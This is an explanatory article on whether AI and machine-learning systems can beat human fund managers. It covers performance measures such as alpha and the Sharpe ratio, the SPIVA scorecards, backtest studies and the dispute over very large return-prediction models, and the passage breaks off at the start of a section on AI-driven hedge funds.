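# Can AI systems beat human fund managers, and do groups of agents invest better than individuals?

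## What would it take for an AI system to beat human fund managers?

An investment fund pools the money of many savers or institutions and pays a manager to invest it in shares, bonds or other assets. An active manager picks investments to try to beat the market. A passive manager runs an index fund, which holds the securities in a published index, such as the S&P 500 of large American companies, in the proportions the index sets. Investors compare an active manager with a benchmark, the passive portfolio they could have held instead.

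Active managers have used computers for decades. Discretionary managers choose investments by judgement, while quantitative funds trade by coded rules or statistical models. AI-driven funds base their investment decisions on machine learning or related methods, rather than using them only to support research. More recently, researchers and companies have built language-model agents. These programs give market data and tools to a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and carry out the trades it chooses.

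Whether any of these systems can earn more than human managers, and keep earning more, depends heavily on how performance is measured. A fund can post a high return for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a rising market, borrowing to buy more shares, or one large bet that happened to pay off.

### Alpha and the Sharpe ratio

Economists separate skill from market exposure with a regression, which fits the fund's returns to the returns of portfolios that anyone could have held cheaply:

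r = α + Σβf + ε

In the equation, r is the fund's return above cash over a period, usually a month. Each f is the return on a factor. One factor is the market as a whole, also measured above cash, and the others are portfolios that capture a trait many stocks share, such as small size or recent gains. Each β is a factor exposure, which measures how strongly the fund moves with that factor. The ε is the part of each period's return that the rest of the equation doesn't explain, and it averages zero. Alpha (α) is the average return left after subtracting what the fund's factor exposures would have earned.

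Suppose the market earns 14% above cash in a year. A fund with a market exposure of 1.3 should earn 18.2% above cash from that exposure alone. If it earns 17%, it beats the index by three points but has an alpha of minus 1.2%. An investor could have done better by borrowing a little and buying an index fund. A cautious fund with an exposure of 0.5 should earn 7%. If it earns 9%, it trails the index by five points but has an alpha of 2%.

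Alpha depends on which factors are used to calculate it, so a claim of alpha means little without a list of them. Michael Jensen used only the market when he introduced the measure in 1968. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French added company size and cheapness in 1993, and Mark Carhart added momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, in 1997. A manager who bought recent winners had alpha by Jensen's method but much less by Carhart's, and the same is true of a machine-learning model that has rediscovered momentum.

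The Sharpe ratio is a simpler measure, the average return above cash divided by the volatility of that return. A fund that earns 8% a year above cash with a volatility of 16% has a ratio of 0.5. A fund that earns 5% above cash with a volatility of 5% has a ratio of 1.0, and an investor who wants a higher return can borrow at the cash rate to hold twice as much of it, earning 10% above cash with a volatility of 10%. This borrowing doesn't improve the ratio because it scales return and volatility equally. The ratio does not separate alpha from market exposure, so an index fund has a high ratio in a calm, rising market. It also makes strategies that collect small, steady gains and occasionally lose a great deal look better than they are, which is one reason to ask for the worst drawdown too, the largest fall from a peak in the portfolio's value to a later low.

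All of this has to hold after fees and trading costs. Managers charge fees whether or not they have skill. Trading costs depend on how often the portfolio turns over. A strategy that replaces all its holdings every month, at 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each sale and each purchase, spends 2.4% a year. Large orders also push prices against the trader, so every strategy has a capacity, the amount of money it can run before its own trades use up its advantage. A backtest, which simulates a strategy's trades in past markets, may show 5% of alpha on a million dollars and still be almost no evidence of how the strategy would perform with a billion.

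### How human managers have done

The usual scorecard for human managers is SPIVA, short for "S&P Indices Versus Active", which S&P Dow Jones Indices has published since 2002. The company has an interest in the result because it licenses its indices to index funds. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) explains that SPIVA includes every fund that existed at the start of the period, and that a fund that later closed or merged counts as having lost to the index. Leaving those funds out would make managers' results look better than they were.

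| Period | US funds | Benchmark | Trailed after fees | Trailed before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2026 | Large-cap | S&P 500 | 67% | – |
| 2025 | Large-cap | S&P 500 | 79% | – |
| 10 years to 2025 | Large-cap | S&P 500 | 86% | 78% |
| 10 years to 2025 | All equity | S&P 1500 | 90% | 84% |
| 15 years to 2024 | Large-cap | S&P 500 | 90% | – |
| 20 years to 2025 | All equity | S&P 1500 | 95% | – |

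The half-year figure comes from *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), the ten-year figures from *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty), and the twenty-year figure from *Active Management's Persistent Failure* by the investment writer Swedroe. A majority of large-cap funds beat the S&P 500 in only three of the 25 years on record. IFA's *Active Fund Managers vs. Indexes* quotes S&P's finding that no category of stock or bond fund, domestic or international, had a majority that beat their benchmarks over the fifteen years to 2025.

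The share of funds that trail their index varies widely from year to year. On average across categories, 70% of bond funds trailed in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026), and 38% in the first half of 2026. Only 38% of emerging-market share funds trailed in that half-year. The failure rate rises over longer periods, and simple arithmetic explains much of the rise. Suppose a typical fund can expect to fall 2 points a year short of its index, with random deviations of 5 points a year. The shortfall grows in proportion to time, but the noise grows only with the square root of time. The chance of trailing is then 66% over one year, 90% over ten and 96% over twenty. These made-up inputs give results close to S&P's counts, although real funds differ from one another and fund closures account for part of the failure rate.

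Fees explain only part of the shortfall. When S&P adds each fund's expenses back to its return, 78% of large-cap funds still trail over ten years, though this count covers 605 funds and the after-fee count covers 937. Pension funds and other institutions, which can bargain over fees, did no better, with 87% of their large-cap accounts trailing after fees and 82% before. The exceptions are among funds that buy smaller companies. Most mutual funds that buy small, fast-growing companies kept up before fees, when 44% trailed, but 66% trailed after fees.

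The scorecard's harshness is disputed. In May 2026 the finance professors Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley recalculated it with three changes. They compared active funds with real index funds instead of a costless index, weighted the results by assets, and credited closed funds with their returns while they were open. In its release *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026), the Investment Adviser Association, the trade body that supported the study, reports that 43% of the money in US equity funds outperformed over the five years to 2024, whereas SPIVA had 15% of funds outperforming. Over twenty years, 55% of assets trailed, compared with 92% of funds in SPIVA.

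Robin Powell, a journalist who works for an adviser that sells index portfolios, sets out the objections, many of them from Jeffrey Ptak of the research firm Morningstar. Ptak accepts the switch to real index funds. Weighting by assets is more doubtful as a test of managers, because the largest 1% of funds hold about a third of all the money and charge roughly half as much as the smallest quarter of funds. Funds also tend to grow large after they have done well. Crediting closed funds leaves out what their investors had to do next. These objections seem fair, but the two counts also measure different things. Counting funds shows how often managers succeed, which is the relevant baseline for a contest between managers and machines, while counting dollars shows how savers fared. Even by the method more favorable to managers, most of the money in equity funds trailed index funds.

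Morningstar, which compares active funds with real index funds, reaches the same broad conclusion as S&P. Morningstar (2026) found that 13% of active US large-cap funds survived and beat the average comparable passive fund over the decade to June 2026. For equity funds in Europe, *European Active/Passive Barometer* (Gorbatikov and Garcia-Zarate, 2026) reports a ten-year success rate of 11.9%. Neither company counts hedge funds, the lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors where most AI-driven trading takes place.

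### How long a record has to be

Some managers do win, and the difficulty is telling the good ones from the lucky ones. The average of T years of returns has a standard error of σ/√T, where σ is the residual volatility, the yearly volatility of ε in the regression. Dividing alpha by its standard error gives the t-statistic, α√T/σ. Researchers usually ask for a value of 2, which a manager with no alpha would reach by luck about one time in forty. Setting the expression equal to 2 and solving for T gives the number of years:

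T = (2σ/α)²

With residual volatility of 8% a year, a manager whose true alpha is 4% needs a 16-year record to have an expected t-statistic of 2, the threshold used here for establishing alpha. An alpha of 2% takes 64 years, which is longer than a career. Even after that long, the manager has only an even chance of reaching the threshold. For an 80% chance, a manager with a 4% alpha needs a record of about 32 years.

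Using daily prices does not shorten the wait. Splitting a year into 250 trading days gives more observations, but each contains a proportionally smaller share of the alpha, and the precision of the average depends on how much calendar time the record covers. This is a problem for AI trading contests, which tend to last weeks or months. Over three months, a portfolio with 8% annual residual volatility would need to beat the return explained by its factor exposures by 8 percentage points to reach a t-statistic of 2. An agent that holds a handful of stocks might have residual volatility of 30%, and would need to beat it by 30 points.

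Skill is harder to tell from luck when there are many competitors. Among 1,000 managers with no alpha, about 25 will show a t-statistic above 2, and the best will typically show one above 3. The same calculation applies to one developer who tests 1,000 versions of a trading model and publishes the best. Swedroe says that fewer than 2% of active funds now show statistically significant alpha, down from the roughly 20% that Charles Ellis reported in his classic work. If the usual threshold applies, that is slightly fewer than luck alone would produce among funds with zero alpha after costs, which suggests that the typical fund's true alpha is below zero.

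Another test of skill is whether winning funds keep winning. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found that 4.5% of the large-cap funds ranked in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years. Chance would give 6.25%, and they read the result as evidence of luck. But 4.5% is 15 funds out of 334, compared with about 21 expected by chance, and a gap of six is well within the noise. By contrast, 49% of the funds in the top half in 2023 stayed there through 2025, about twice the 25% expected by chance.

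We can learn little about individual managers from either result, probably because the funds' returns were correlated. Of the large-cap funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49% were in the top quarter for 2023–2025, and only 6% of the earlier top quarter stayed there. Funds with similar factor exposures rising and falling together would produce such a reversal, but luck or lasting skill would not. Large companies beat smaller ones in each of the three years to 2025, so a fund that favored the largest companies could succeed every year on what was a single bet.

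### Why excess returns are scarce

*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) shows why the average active dollar must earn less than the average passive one after costs. Passive investors hold every security in proportion to its share of the market, so before costs they earn the market's return. Active investors hold the rest of the market, so before costs they must earn the same return on average. Let w be the share of the market in active hands, R_m the market's return and R_a the return on the average active dollar. Then R_m = wR_a + (1 − w)R_m, and therefore R_a = R_m. Active investors fall behind after costs because they pay more.

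The proof makes no assumption about investors' skill, so it applies to machines as well as people. Whatever one active investor gains relative to the market, another loses. Professionals as a group can still win at the expense of amateurs, since mutual funds hold only part of the actively invested money. Swedroe thinks this source of profit has been shrinking as professionals have come to do more of the trading.

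Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that Sharpe's equality holds only if the market portfolio never changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers add and drop members, so even passive investors must trade to keep up. Active investors can profit by taking the other side of those trades, so in aggregate they can be worth positive fees. Pedersen has a commercial interest in this conclusion as a principal at AQR, a large quantitative manager, but the logic is sound. It does not show which active managers collect the gain.

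Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that some reward for information has to remain. If prices already reflected everything anyone could learn, nobody could recover the cost of research, so everybody would stop doing it and prices would stop reflecting anything. The market settles where research earns a return before costs, but the last investor to do it only breaks even after them.

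The most natural way for an AI system to beat human managers is therefore to extract the same information more cheaply than the marginal analyst and keep the difference. That advantage shrinks as others adopt the tool. If every fund can have a model read every company filing for a few cents, reading filings should eventually earn only about that much.

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Jonathan Berk and Richard Green added the behaviour of clients. In their model some managers are skilled, but each strategy earns less as it grows. Investors watch the record and send money to the managers who seem good until the expected alpha after fees falls to zero. Suppose a manager could earn 6% of alpha on a tiny fund, loses one point for every billion dollars under management, and charges 1%. The fund grows to $5 billion, where alpha is 1% before the fee and zero after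 it, and the manager collects $50 million a year. A weaker manager who starts from 3% stops growing at $2 billion and collects $20 million a year, but clients of both managers earn zero alpha after fees.

So the SPIVA figures do not prove that human managers lack skill, since able managers may keep the gains as fees and leave clients with poor returns. But the model does not fully explain the record, because it predicts zero alpha for clients on average and the typical fund has done worse. An AI system with good returns would also attract money, which would then lower its returns. An owner who turns away outside investors can avoid this until their own money reaches the strategy's capacity.

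Publication can reduce a strategy's returns, as inflows can. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined portfolios based on 97 characteristics that academic studies had reported as predictors of stock returns. Compared with returns during the original study's sample period, average returns before trading costs were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop is an upper limit on how much of the original return came from chance patterns that researchers found by searching the data. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who read the research and traded on it. Backtested returns of AI strategies should be discounted by at least a similar amount. The advantage of AI-driven hedge funds has also faded over time.

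### The best case for machines

Against all this, machines have one structural advantage, and Richard Grinold's *The Fundamental Law of Active Management* (1989) describes it. The information ratio is alpha divided by residual volatility, a Sharpe ratio for the part of the return that the factors do not explain. Grinold's approximation is

information ratio ≈ forecasting skill × √(number of independent bets per year)

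where forecasting skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. A correlation of 1 would be clairvoyance; in share markets 0.05 is respectable. An analyst who knows 25 companies very well, with a skill of 0.10 and one independent bet a year on each, has an information ratio of 0.5. A model with a fifth of that skill, 0.02, needs 2,500 independent bets to reach a ratio of 1.0. People cannot study 2,500 situations a year with any care, whereas software can, and it does not have to be as good as the analyst on any single one.

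Reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes (2 ÷ information ratio)² years, so the law implies that it takes 4 ÷ skill² independent bets in total. With skill of 0.05 that is 1,600 bets, which takes 16 years at 100 bets a year but only one year at 1,600. Skill can therefore be demonstrated far sooner for a good high-frequency or broadly diversified system than for a stock picker with a concentrated portfolio.

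The weak point is the assumption that the bets are independent. Positions in 1,000 cheap stocks are largely one bet on cheapness. If the payoffs of N bets all have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent bets, which never exceeds 1/ρ however many positions the system adds. A correlation of just 0.02 turns 1,000 bets into about 48. With skill of 0.05, the information ratio drops from 1.6 to 0.35, and the time needed to establish it rises from under two years to more than thirty. Forecasts repeated over time can also be correlated, so a model that reissues its forecast every day from the same quarterly accounts has not made sixty new bets. Language models may be especially prone to making correlated bets, since one mistaken belief about, say, interest rates can affect their forecasts for hundreds of companies.

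The formula also ignores trading costs, which add up when a strategy makes thousands of bets, and assumes that the manager can act fully on every forecast. If a fund may not sell short (bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares), the most it can do about a small company it expects to do badly is not own it. In 2002, Roger Clarke, Harindra de Silva and Steven Thorley added a term for this, the transfer coefficient, which measures how closely the actual positions follow the forecasts. A transfer coefficient of 0.5 halves the information ratio.

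### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that an AI system "beats fund managers" may mean that it did better than the average manager, beat the index after costs, or earned lasting alpha. Each claim requires quite different evidence.

The easiest standard is to beat the average manager, which an index fund does in most years without forecasting. Whether a system meets it also depends on how the average is calculated. In 2025 the S&P 500 returned 17.9% with dividends. Funds in S&P's large-cap core category returned 14.3% if each fund counts equally and 19.7% if each is weighted by size, the widest gap since 2008, according to Ganti. A system that returned 16% would have beaten the equal-weighted average but trailed both the size-weighted average and the index. The comparison is still of some use to a fund company, which might replace expensive analysts with a cheap system that is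 no better, but it is of little use to a saver who can buy an index fund.

Most savers care about beating the index after costs, which most human managers fail to do over ten years. If the index is a poor match for a system's portfolio, the system can beat it without any skill at forecasting. A system with a market exposure of 1.3 will tend to beat the index whenever the market does well, and a portfolio of large technology companies would have beaten it for much of the past decade.

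Lasting alpha is much harder to show. The system must earn a positive return after subtracting fees and trading costs and adjusting for a reasonable set of factors, in a period that its developers could not have used to build or select it. The record must contain enough independent bets to rule out luck, which takes decades for a concentrated portfolio. The strategy must also keep working with a useful amount of money in it and after competitors have noticed it. A system can meet all these conditions and still trail a rising index if it keeps its market exposure low.

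## Do machine-learning forecasts beat the market and human stock pickers in historical data?

Most AI-driven funds are young, so the long records needed to establish alpha exist mostly in backtests. Most of these backtests use conventional machine learning, which fits a formula to a large table of numbers, rather than language models. Conventional models still compete with language models, and have matched or beaten them on Chinese stocks. The backtested returns of conventional models are very high, but it is less clear how much of those returns an investor could have collected.

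### How researchers build a machine-learning strategy

Researchers start with a table that has one row for each stock in each month. Each row lists facts an investor could have known at the end of that month, such as the company's size, its recent stock returns and its profits relative to its share price. The row also includes the stock's return over the following month, which the model has to forecast. Researchers must date each fact by when it became public. A company's December accounts may not appear until March, so using them in a January forecast would introduce look-ahead bias, the error of relying on information before it was available.

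Researchers then split the table by date into training, validation and test periods. They fit the model on the training period and use the validation period to choose settings that control its complexity, such as how heavily to penalize large coefficients. They don't use the test period in either step, so forecasts for those years show how well the finished model predicts new data. The split has to be by date because if researchers assigned rows at random, some stocks from October 1987 would end up in the training data and reveal that the others had crashed too.

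To turn forecasts into a portfolio, the program ranks all stocks by forecast return at the end of each month, buys the top tenth and sells short an equal dollar amount of the bottom tenth. The portfolio earns the difference between the two groups' returns, so a general rise or fall in the market largely cancels out. After each monthly ranking, the program trades into the new groups.

Researchers also have to decide how much of each stock to hold. A value-weighted portfolio holds companies in proportion to their market value, while an equal-weighted portfolio puts as much money into a tiny company as into Apple. Equal weighting usually looks better in a backtest but is much harder to do in practice.

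### The result that started the field

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, ran this procedure on nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016. They used 94 characteristics of each stock, and also multiplied each characteristic by each of eight economic variables, such as the Treasury-bill rate, so that a model could treat small companies differently when interest rates were high. Adding 74 industry labels brought the total to 920 predictors. To avoid look-ahead bias, they waited at least four months before using quarterly accounts and at least six before using annual ones.

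Training began with 1957–1974 and validation with 1975–1986, which left 30 years, 1987–2016, for testing. Gu and colleagues refitted the models once a year as the test moved forward. They compared thirteen models, from ordinary regression to decision trees and neural networks, and scored the forecasts by

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σr²

where r is a stock's return above cash in one month, r̂ is the forecast, and the sums cover every stock and month in the test period. A model that always forecasts zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. The score is negative if the forecasts are worse than always forecasting zero.

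| Model | Monthly R² | Long-short return per month | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, all 920 predictors | −3.46% | – | – |
| Regression, three predictors | 0.16% | 0.94% | 0.61 |
| Elastic net (penalized regression) | 0.11% | 0.60% | 0.39 |
| Principal components regression | 0.26% | 1.22% | 0.88 |
| Random forest (averaged decision trees) | 0.33% | 1.62% | 0.98 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.40% | 2.12% | 1.20 |
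| Neural network, four hidden layers | 0.39% | 2.26% | 1.35 |

These portfolios are value-weighted and the returns are before trading costs. The three-predictor regression is the benchmark because it uses only size, cheapness and momentum, which economists already knew about. The four-layer network more than doubled the regression's Sharpe ratio. Ordinary regression on all 920 predictors fitted noise in the training data and performed badly. Trees and networks did better because they allow predictors to interact. For example, the network's forecasts depended on momentum more strongly among large companies than among small ones.

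An R² of 0.40% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between forecasts and outcomes. That is slightly above the 0.05 that counts as respectable in share markets, and the models made thousands of forecasts every month. The four-layer network's portfolio also had an alpha of 1.76% a month, with a t-statistic of 6.0, after adjustment for the market, size, cheapness, profitability, investment and momentum. Luck in a single backtest could not plausibly explain that result. However, the portfolio's maximum drawdown was 52% in log returns, which is a loss of about 40% of its value.

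Roughly two-thirds of the network's advantage in return over the three-predictor regression came from identifying stocks to sell short, which most mutual funds do not do. The network's top tenth of stocks earned 1.75% a month above cash, compared with 1.34% for the regression's. Their Sharpe ratios were 0.81 and 0.79, so the network was barely better after adjusting for risk, though both beat the S&P 500's 0.51. The network's bottom group lost 0.52% a month, while the regression's gained 0.40%. But Gu and colleagues found that the short side of every model's portfolio was essentially flat after 2000.

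### How much survives in stocks that investors can trade

The forecasts relied mostly on recent price trends, followed by how easily a stock trades and how volatile it is. Price trends change quickly, so the portfolios had to as well. For the neural networks, monthly turnover was between 110% and 130%. At 10 basis points per trade, a monthly turnover of 127% costs about 1.5% a year, which is small compared with the strategy's 27% return. At 100 basis points, a plausible cost for very small companies, it costs 15% a year. Short selling also requires paying fees to borrow shares, and these are often high for the stocks with the worst forecasts.

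The results depend heavily on small companies. With stocks weighted equally, the four-layer network's portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 2.45, which fell to 1.69 when Gu and colleagues excluded companies whose size would put them in the bottom fifth of the New York Stock Exchange.

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2019), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, examined this weakness across several deep-learning methods. They excluded microcaps (the tiniest listed companies) and firms in financial distress to limit the models to stocks that were relatively cheap to trade (Advisor Perspectives, 2023). Each exclusion considerably weakened the profits, as did leaving out periods of high market volatility. Reasonable trading costs reduced profits further because turnover was high and some methods took extreme positions. The models had made most of their money where mispricing is difficult or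 risky for other investors to correct, which is probably why it had persisted.

Avramov and colleagues still found that the models identified mispriced stocks, in ways consistent with most of the pricing anomalies economists had documented. According to finews.asia, Cheng also pointed to lower downside risk and to gains during crises, including the 1987 crash and the end of the technology bubble. An institution might pay for those benefits even if the average return were modest.

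One result in Gu and colleagues' study seems to contradict this. Their three-layer network had an R² of 0.70% among the 1,000 largest stocks and only 0.45% among the 1,000 smallest, which they took as reassurance that the models were not just exploiting illiquid companies. But the score measures forecasts against zero, so correctly forecasting that the whole market will rise improves it, and market movements explain more of the variation in large stocks. A long-short portfolio earns nothing from that kind of forecast and depends instead on predicting which large stocks will do better than other large stocks.

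In *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Lasse Pedersen found that models that ignore trading costs rely too much on short-lived signals in small stocks and have poor returns after costs. A method that weighs each forecast against the cost of acting on it does much better. The Sharpe ratio of 1.35 is for an investor who pays no trading costs. A real investor should expect a lower ratio, and how much lower depends on the amount of money invested and how carefully the program trades.

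Backtests also benefit from hindsight in the choice of predictors. Gu and colleagues took their 94 characteristics from the academic literature, and researchers had found many of them by searching data from the same decades. Investors in 1987 didn't have that list, and returns on such predictors tend to shrink after publication. Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, removed most of this benefit by starting from a very large set of signals built mechanically from company accounts. Their strategies still made money in the test period, but considerably less than those in studies that used hand-picked predictors. Their results are probably the better guide to what an investor with a fast computer but no knowledge of future research could have earned.

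### The dispute over very large models

Gu and colleagues found that adding layers to a neural network stopped helping after the third or fourth, and they suspected that share-price data is too scarce and noisy to support deeper networks. Kelly later argued that finance needs much larger models. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou proved that, under their assumptions, models with fewer parameters than observations understate how predictable returns are.

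This contradicts a standard rule of statistics, to use as few parameters as possible. Suppose a regression has 12 months of data. With 12 coefficients, it can match every month exactly, including the noise, and its forecasts then vary wildly. With 12,000 coefficients, infinitely many combinations match the data exactly, and the method selects the one with the smallest coefficients. Smaller coefficients make the forecasts vary less, so the errors fall again as the model grows. Statisticians call this pattern double descent, and it helps explain why very large neural networks work so well on images and text.

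Kelly, Malamud and Zhou tested the idea on the US stock market with 15 predictors, including the dividend yield, inflation and interest rates. They combined these using random weights, passed each combination through a wave function such as a sine, and repeated the process with new weights to create as many as 12,000 predictors. The model used the latest 12 months of data to forecast the market's next monthly return, and the forecast determined how much of the market to hold. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 on data from 1926 to 2020, and an alpha relative to the market with a t-statistic of 2.9. Kelly advises analysts to use the largest model they can compute, but only with plausibly relevant predictors. Kelly also works for AQR, a quantitative investment manager with a commercial interest in the subject.

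A timing strategy that needs only one year of data would be remarkable, because the dividend yield can take decades to move through its range. *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) reports that at least six papers had challenged the result by August 2025.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the model was doing. When a regression without a penalty has more predictors than months, its forecast is always a weighted sum of the past returns it was fitted to:

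r̂ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

Here r₁ is last month's market return and r₁₂ is the return a year ago. The weights depend only on the predictors, and a past month gets a large weight if its predictors were similar to today's. Most predictors change slowly, so the most recent month is nearly always the most similar, and the forecast becomes a kind of momentum, high when the market has recently gone up. When the predictors are volatile, no past month is very similar to the present, so all the weights shrink and the strategy holds less of the market. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou noticed that the strategy tended to sell before recessions and thought it had learned to do so. Nagel considers this a by-product of how the weights respond to volatility.

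If this is right, a simpler rule should perform about as well. Nagel built one that gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then scales the total down when the predictors have been volatile. Its t-statistic was 3.68, against 2.42 for the model with 12,000 features. (The 2.42 is below Kelly's 2.9 mainly because Nagel left out a step that rescaled the returns.) When Nagel included the simple rule as a factor, the large model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic fell to 0.95.

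Nagel also altered the return data so that gains tended to be followed by losses. A model learning from returns should have stopped following the trend, but this one kept the same pattern of weights and lost money relative to the market. In the real data, almost all the model's gains came before the 1970s.

Other critics reached a similar conclusion with different methods. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that, with a large penalty on the coefficients, the model's forecasts had a 97.5% correlation with the average return over the past twelve months. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reproduced the double descent but found that the model never beat a plain historical average. They attributed its apparent forecasting power to the fact that Kelly, Malamud and Zhou had left out the constant term and had not centered the predictors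 around zero, which let the historical average enter the forecast indirectly. When Guo and colleagues centered the predictors, the forecasting power vanished.

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied that the criticisms have "little bearing" on their theory or empirical findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the method limits their size. Daniel Buncic had found that larger models lose their advantage if one first averages the forecasts from many random draws. Kelly and Malamud pointed out that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model.

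That seems a fair answer to Buncic. It does not help with Nagel's objection, because averaging makes little difference when the model has 12,000 features. The distinction between nominal and effective complexity also weakens the advice to use the largest possible model. As Guo and colleagues note, a regression with 1,000 parameters and a huge penalty effectively predicts the historical average, so it is simpler than an ordinary regression with 15 parameters. The critics have the stronger case on timing the US market with a year of data. No model can find a signal in predictors that contain none, even if the theorem is correct.

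Large models could still be useful against a different benchmark. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) derived the conditions under which models of this type beat a forecast of zero, which Laguerre equates with a simple rule of betting on reversals. They usually can if the penalty is large enough, and weaker signals require larger penalties. Beating the zero forecast is harder when the relationship between predictors and returns changes over time, and extra features then make the damage worse. Portfolios built this way did substantially better than the reversal rule. This does not conflict with Guo's result, which used the historical average as the benchmark.

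Complexity is more likely to help when models compare stocks with one another, because each month supplies thousands of observations. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026), portfolios kept improving as the number of candidate signals grew, provided the method could give most of them zero weight. At very high complexity, these sparse portfolios overtook portfolios that used every signal. Gu and colleagues also compared stocks with one another, and they used at least 18 years of training data, so Nagel's argument about 12-month windows does not overturn their results.

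### An AI analyst against 3,300 mutual funds

A high Sharpe ratio for a long-short portfolio does not show that a model would have beaten mutual fund managers working under the usual restrictions. Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh, of Stanford and Boston College, designed a backtest that starts from the funds' own holdings (described in Walsh 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*).

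The researchers first trained their "AI analyst" on market data from 1980 to 1990 and 170 publicly available variables, including interest rates, credit ratings and measures of the tone of company filings. The model was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. They retrained it every year on all the data up to that point, according to LeCompte's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* They then tested it on about 3,300 actively managed US stock funds from 1990 to 2020. Each quarter, the program sorted stocks into ten groups by forecast return and, where it could, replaced a fund's holdings with similar stocks that had better forecasts. If a holding looked especially bad, the program sold it and put the money in an index fund. The altered portfolio kept roughly the same risk and number of stocks as the original. After three months, the researchers recorded the result, reset the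 portfolio to the manager's actual holdings, and started again.

The managers had earned an average of $2.8 million of alpha per quarter, and the program's changes added $17.1 million. The altered portfolios beat 93% of the managers over the thirty years.

Walsh's article puts the improvement at 600%, which is right for alpha, since $17.1 million is 6.1 times $2.8 million. This does not mean that investors would have earned six times as much, because most of a stock fund's return comes from the market. Dollar gains also depend on fund size. A gain of $17.1 million a quarter is $68 million a year, which is 6.8% for a $1 billion fund but 1.4% for a $5 billion fund. The biggest funds also have the most influence on an average in dollars.

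The portfolios are long-only, so the gains do not depend on short sales, and the program could not beat the manager simply by taking more risk. It also did about as well when it could build its own portfolio with few restrictions, which suggests that it did not need the managers' choices as a starting point.

But the altered portfolios existed only on paper. The program changed about half of each portfolio every quarter. A fund that sold and replaced half its holdings every quarter would trade four times its value each year. That would cost it 0.4% a year if trading costs were 10 basis points of the amount traded, and 2% if they were 50. A large fund's trades would also move prices against it. The program relied mainly on simple variables such as company size and trading volume, and if these led it toward small, thinly traded stocks, its gains would have the same problem that Avramov and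 colleagues found in deep-learning strategies.

The comparison also relies on hindsight, even though the model never saw future returns. Leo Breiman published the random forest in 2001, so no manager could have used the method in the first third of the period. Computers in 1990 were far slower, and much of the public information was on paper. The researchers chose their 170 variables after decades of research into what predicts returns. A manager at the time would have had to guess which ones mattered.

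The backtest also assumes that nobody else had the tool, as the researchers acknowledge. Walsh describes the experiment as, in effect, sending an AI analyst back in time to help a single team, and Noh says much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool.

The researchers were trying to measure how much money investors leave behind because public information is expensive to process, and their evidence on that question is good. A manager could have hired enough analysts to do some of this work, but deHaan suggests that firms didn't because of the expense. The 93% figure is much weaker evidence about skill. It would show that managers were bad at their jobs only if the program had beaten them using the methods, computers and research available when they made their decisions. Showing that AI will beat managers now would require the program to beat them when competitors also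 have random forests.

Imitating managers may be easier for machines than outperforming them. Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, found that a model could predict the direction of 71% of mutual fund managers' trades from their past behavior. Such a model might save a fund company a good deal on salaries, but if it accurately copied a manager who trails the index before fees, it would also trail the index.

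## Have funds run by AI earned more than funds run by people?

Real funds pay trading costs, move prices when they trade and compete with rivals that have similar software, so their records don't have the main weaknesses of a backtest. But most records are short, and outsiders often can't tell which funds let a model make the decisions. Many of the best-known figures come from anonymous sources.

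### AI-driven hedge funds before and after 2017

Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, assembled the broadest evidence on hedge funds. They collected more than 116,000 disclosures that investment advisers filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2012 and 2024. They used a language model to categorize each filing, from those of advisers whose AI directly drives investment decisions to those that mention AI only as a risk. They also used job postings to identify which firms were hiring AI staff.

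The study compared returns using the Hedge Fund Research database for 2005–2024 and classified 7,896 US hedge funds by their strategy descriptions. A fund counted as AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned using AI to predict prices and generate trading signals. Funds that used AI only for research support or office work did not count.

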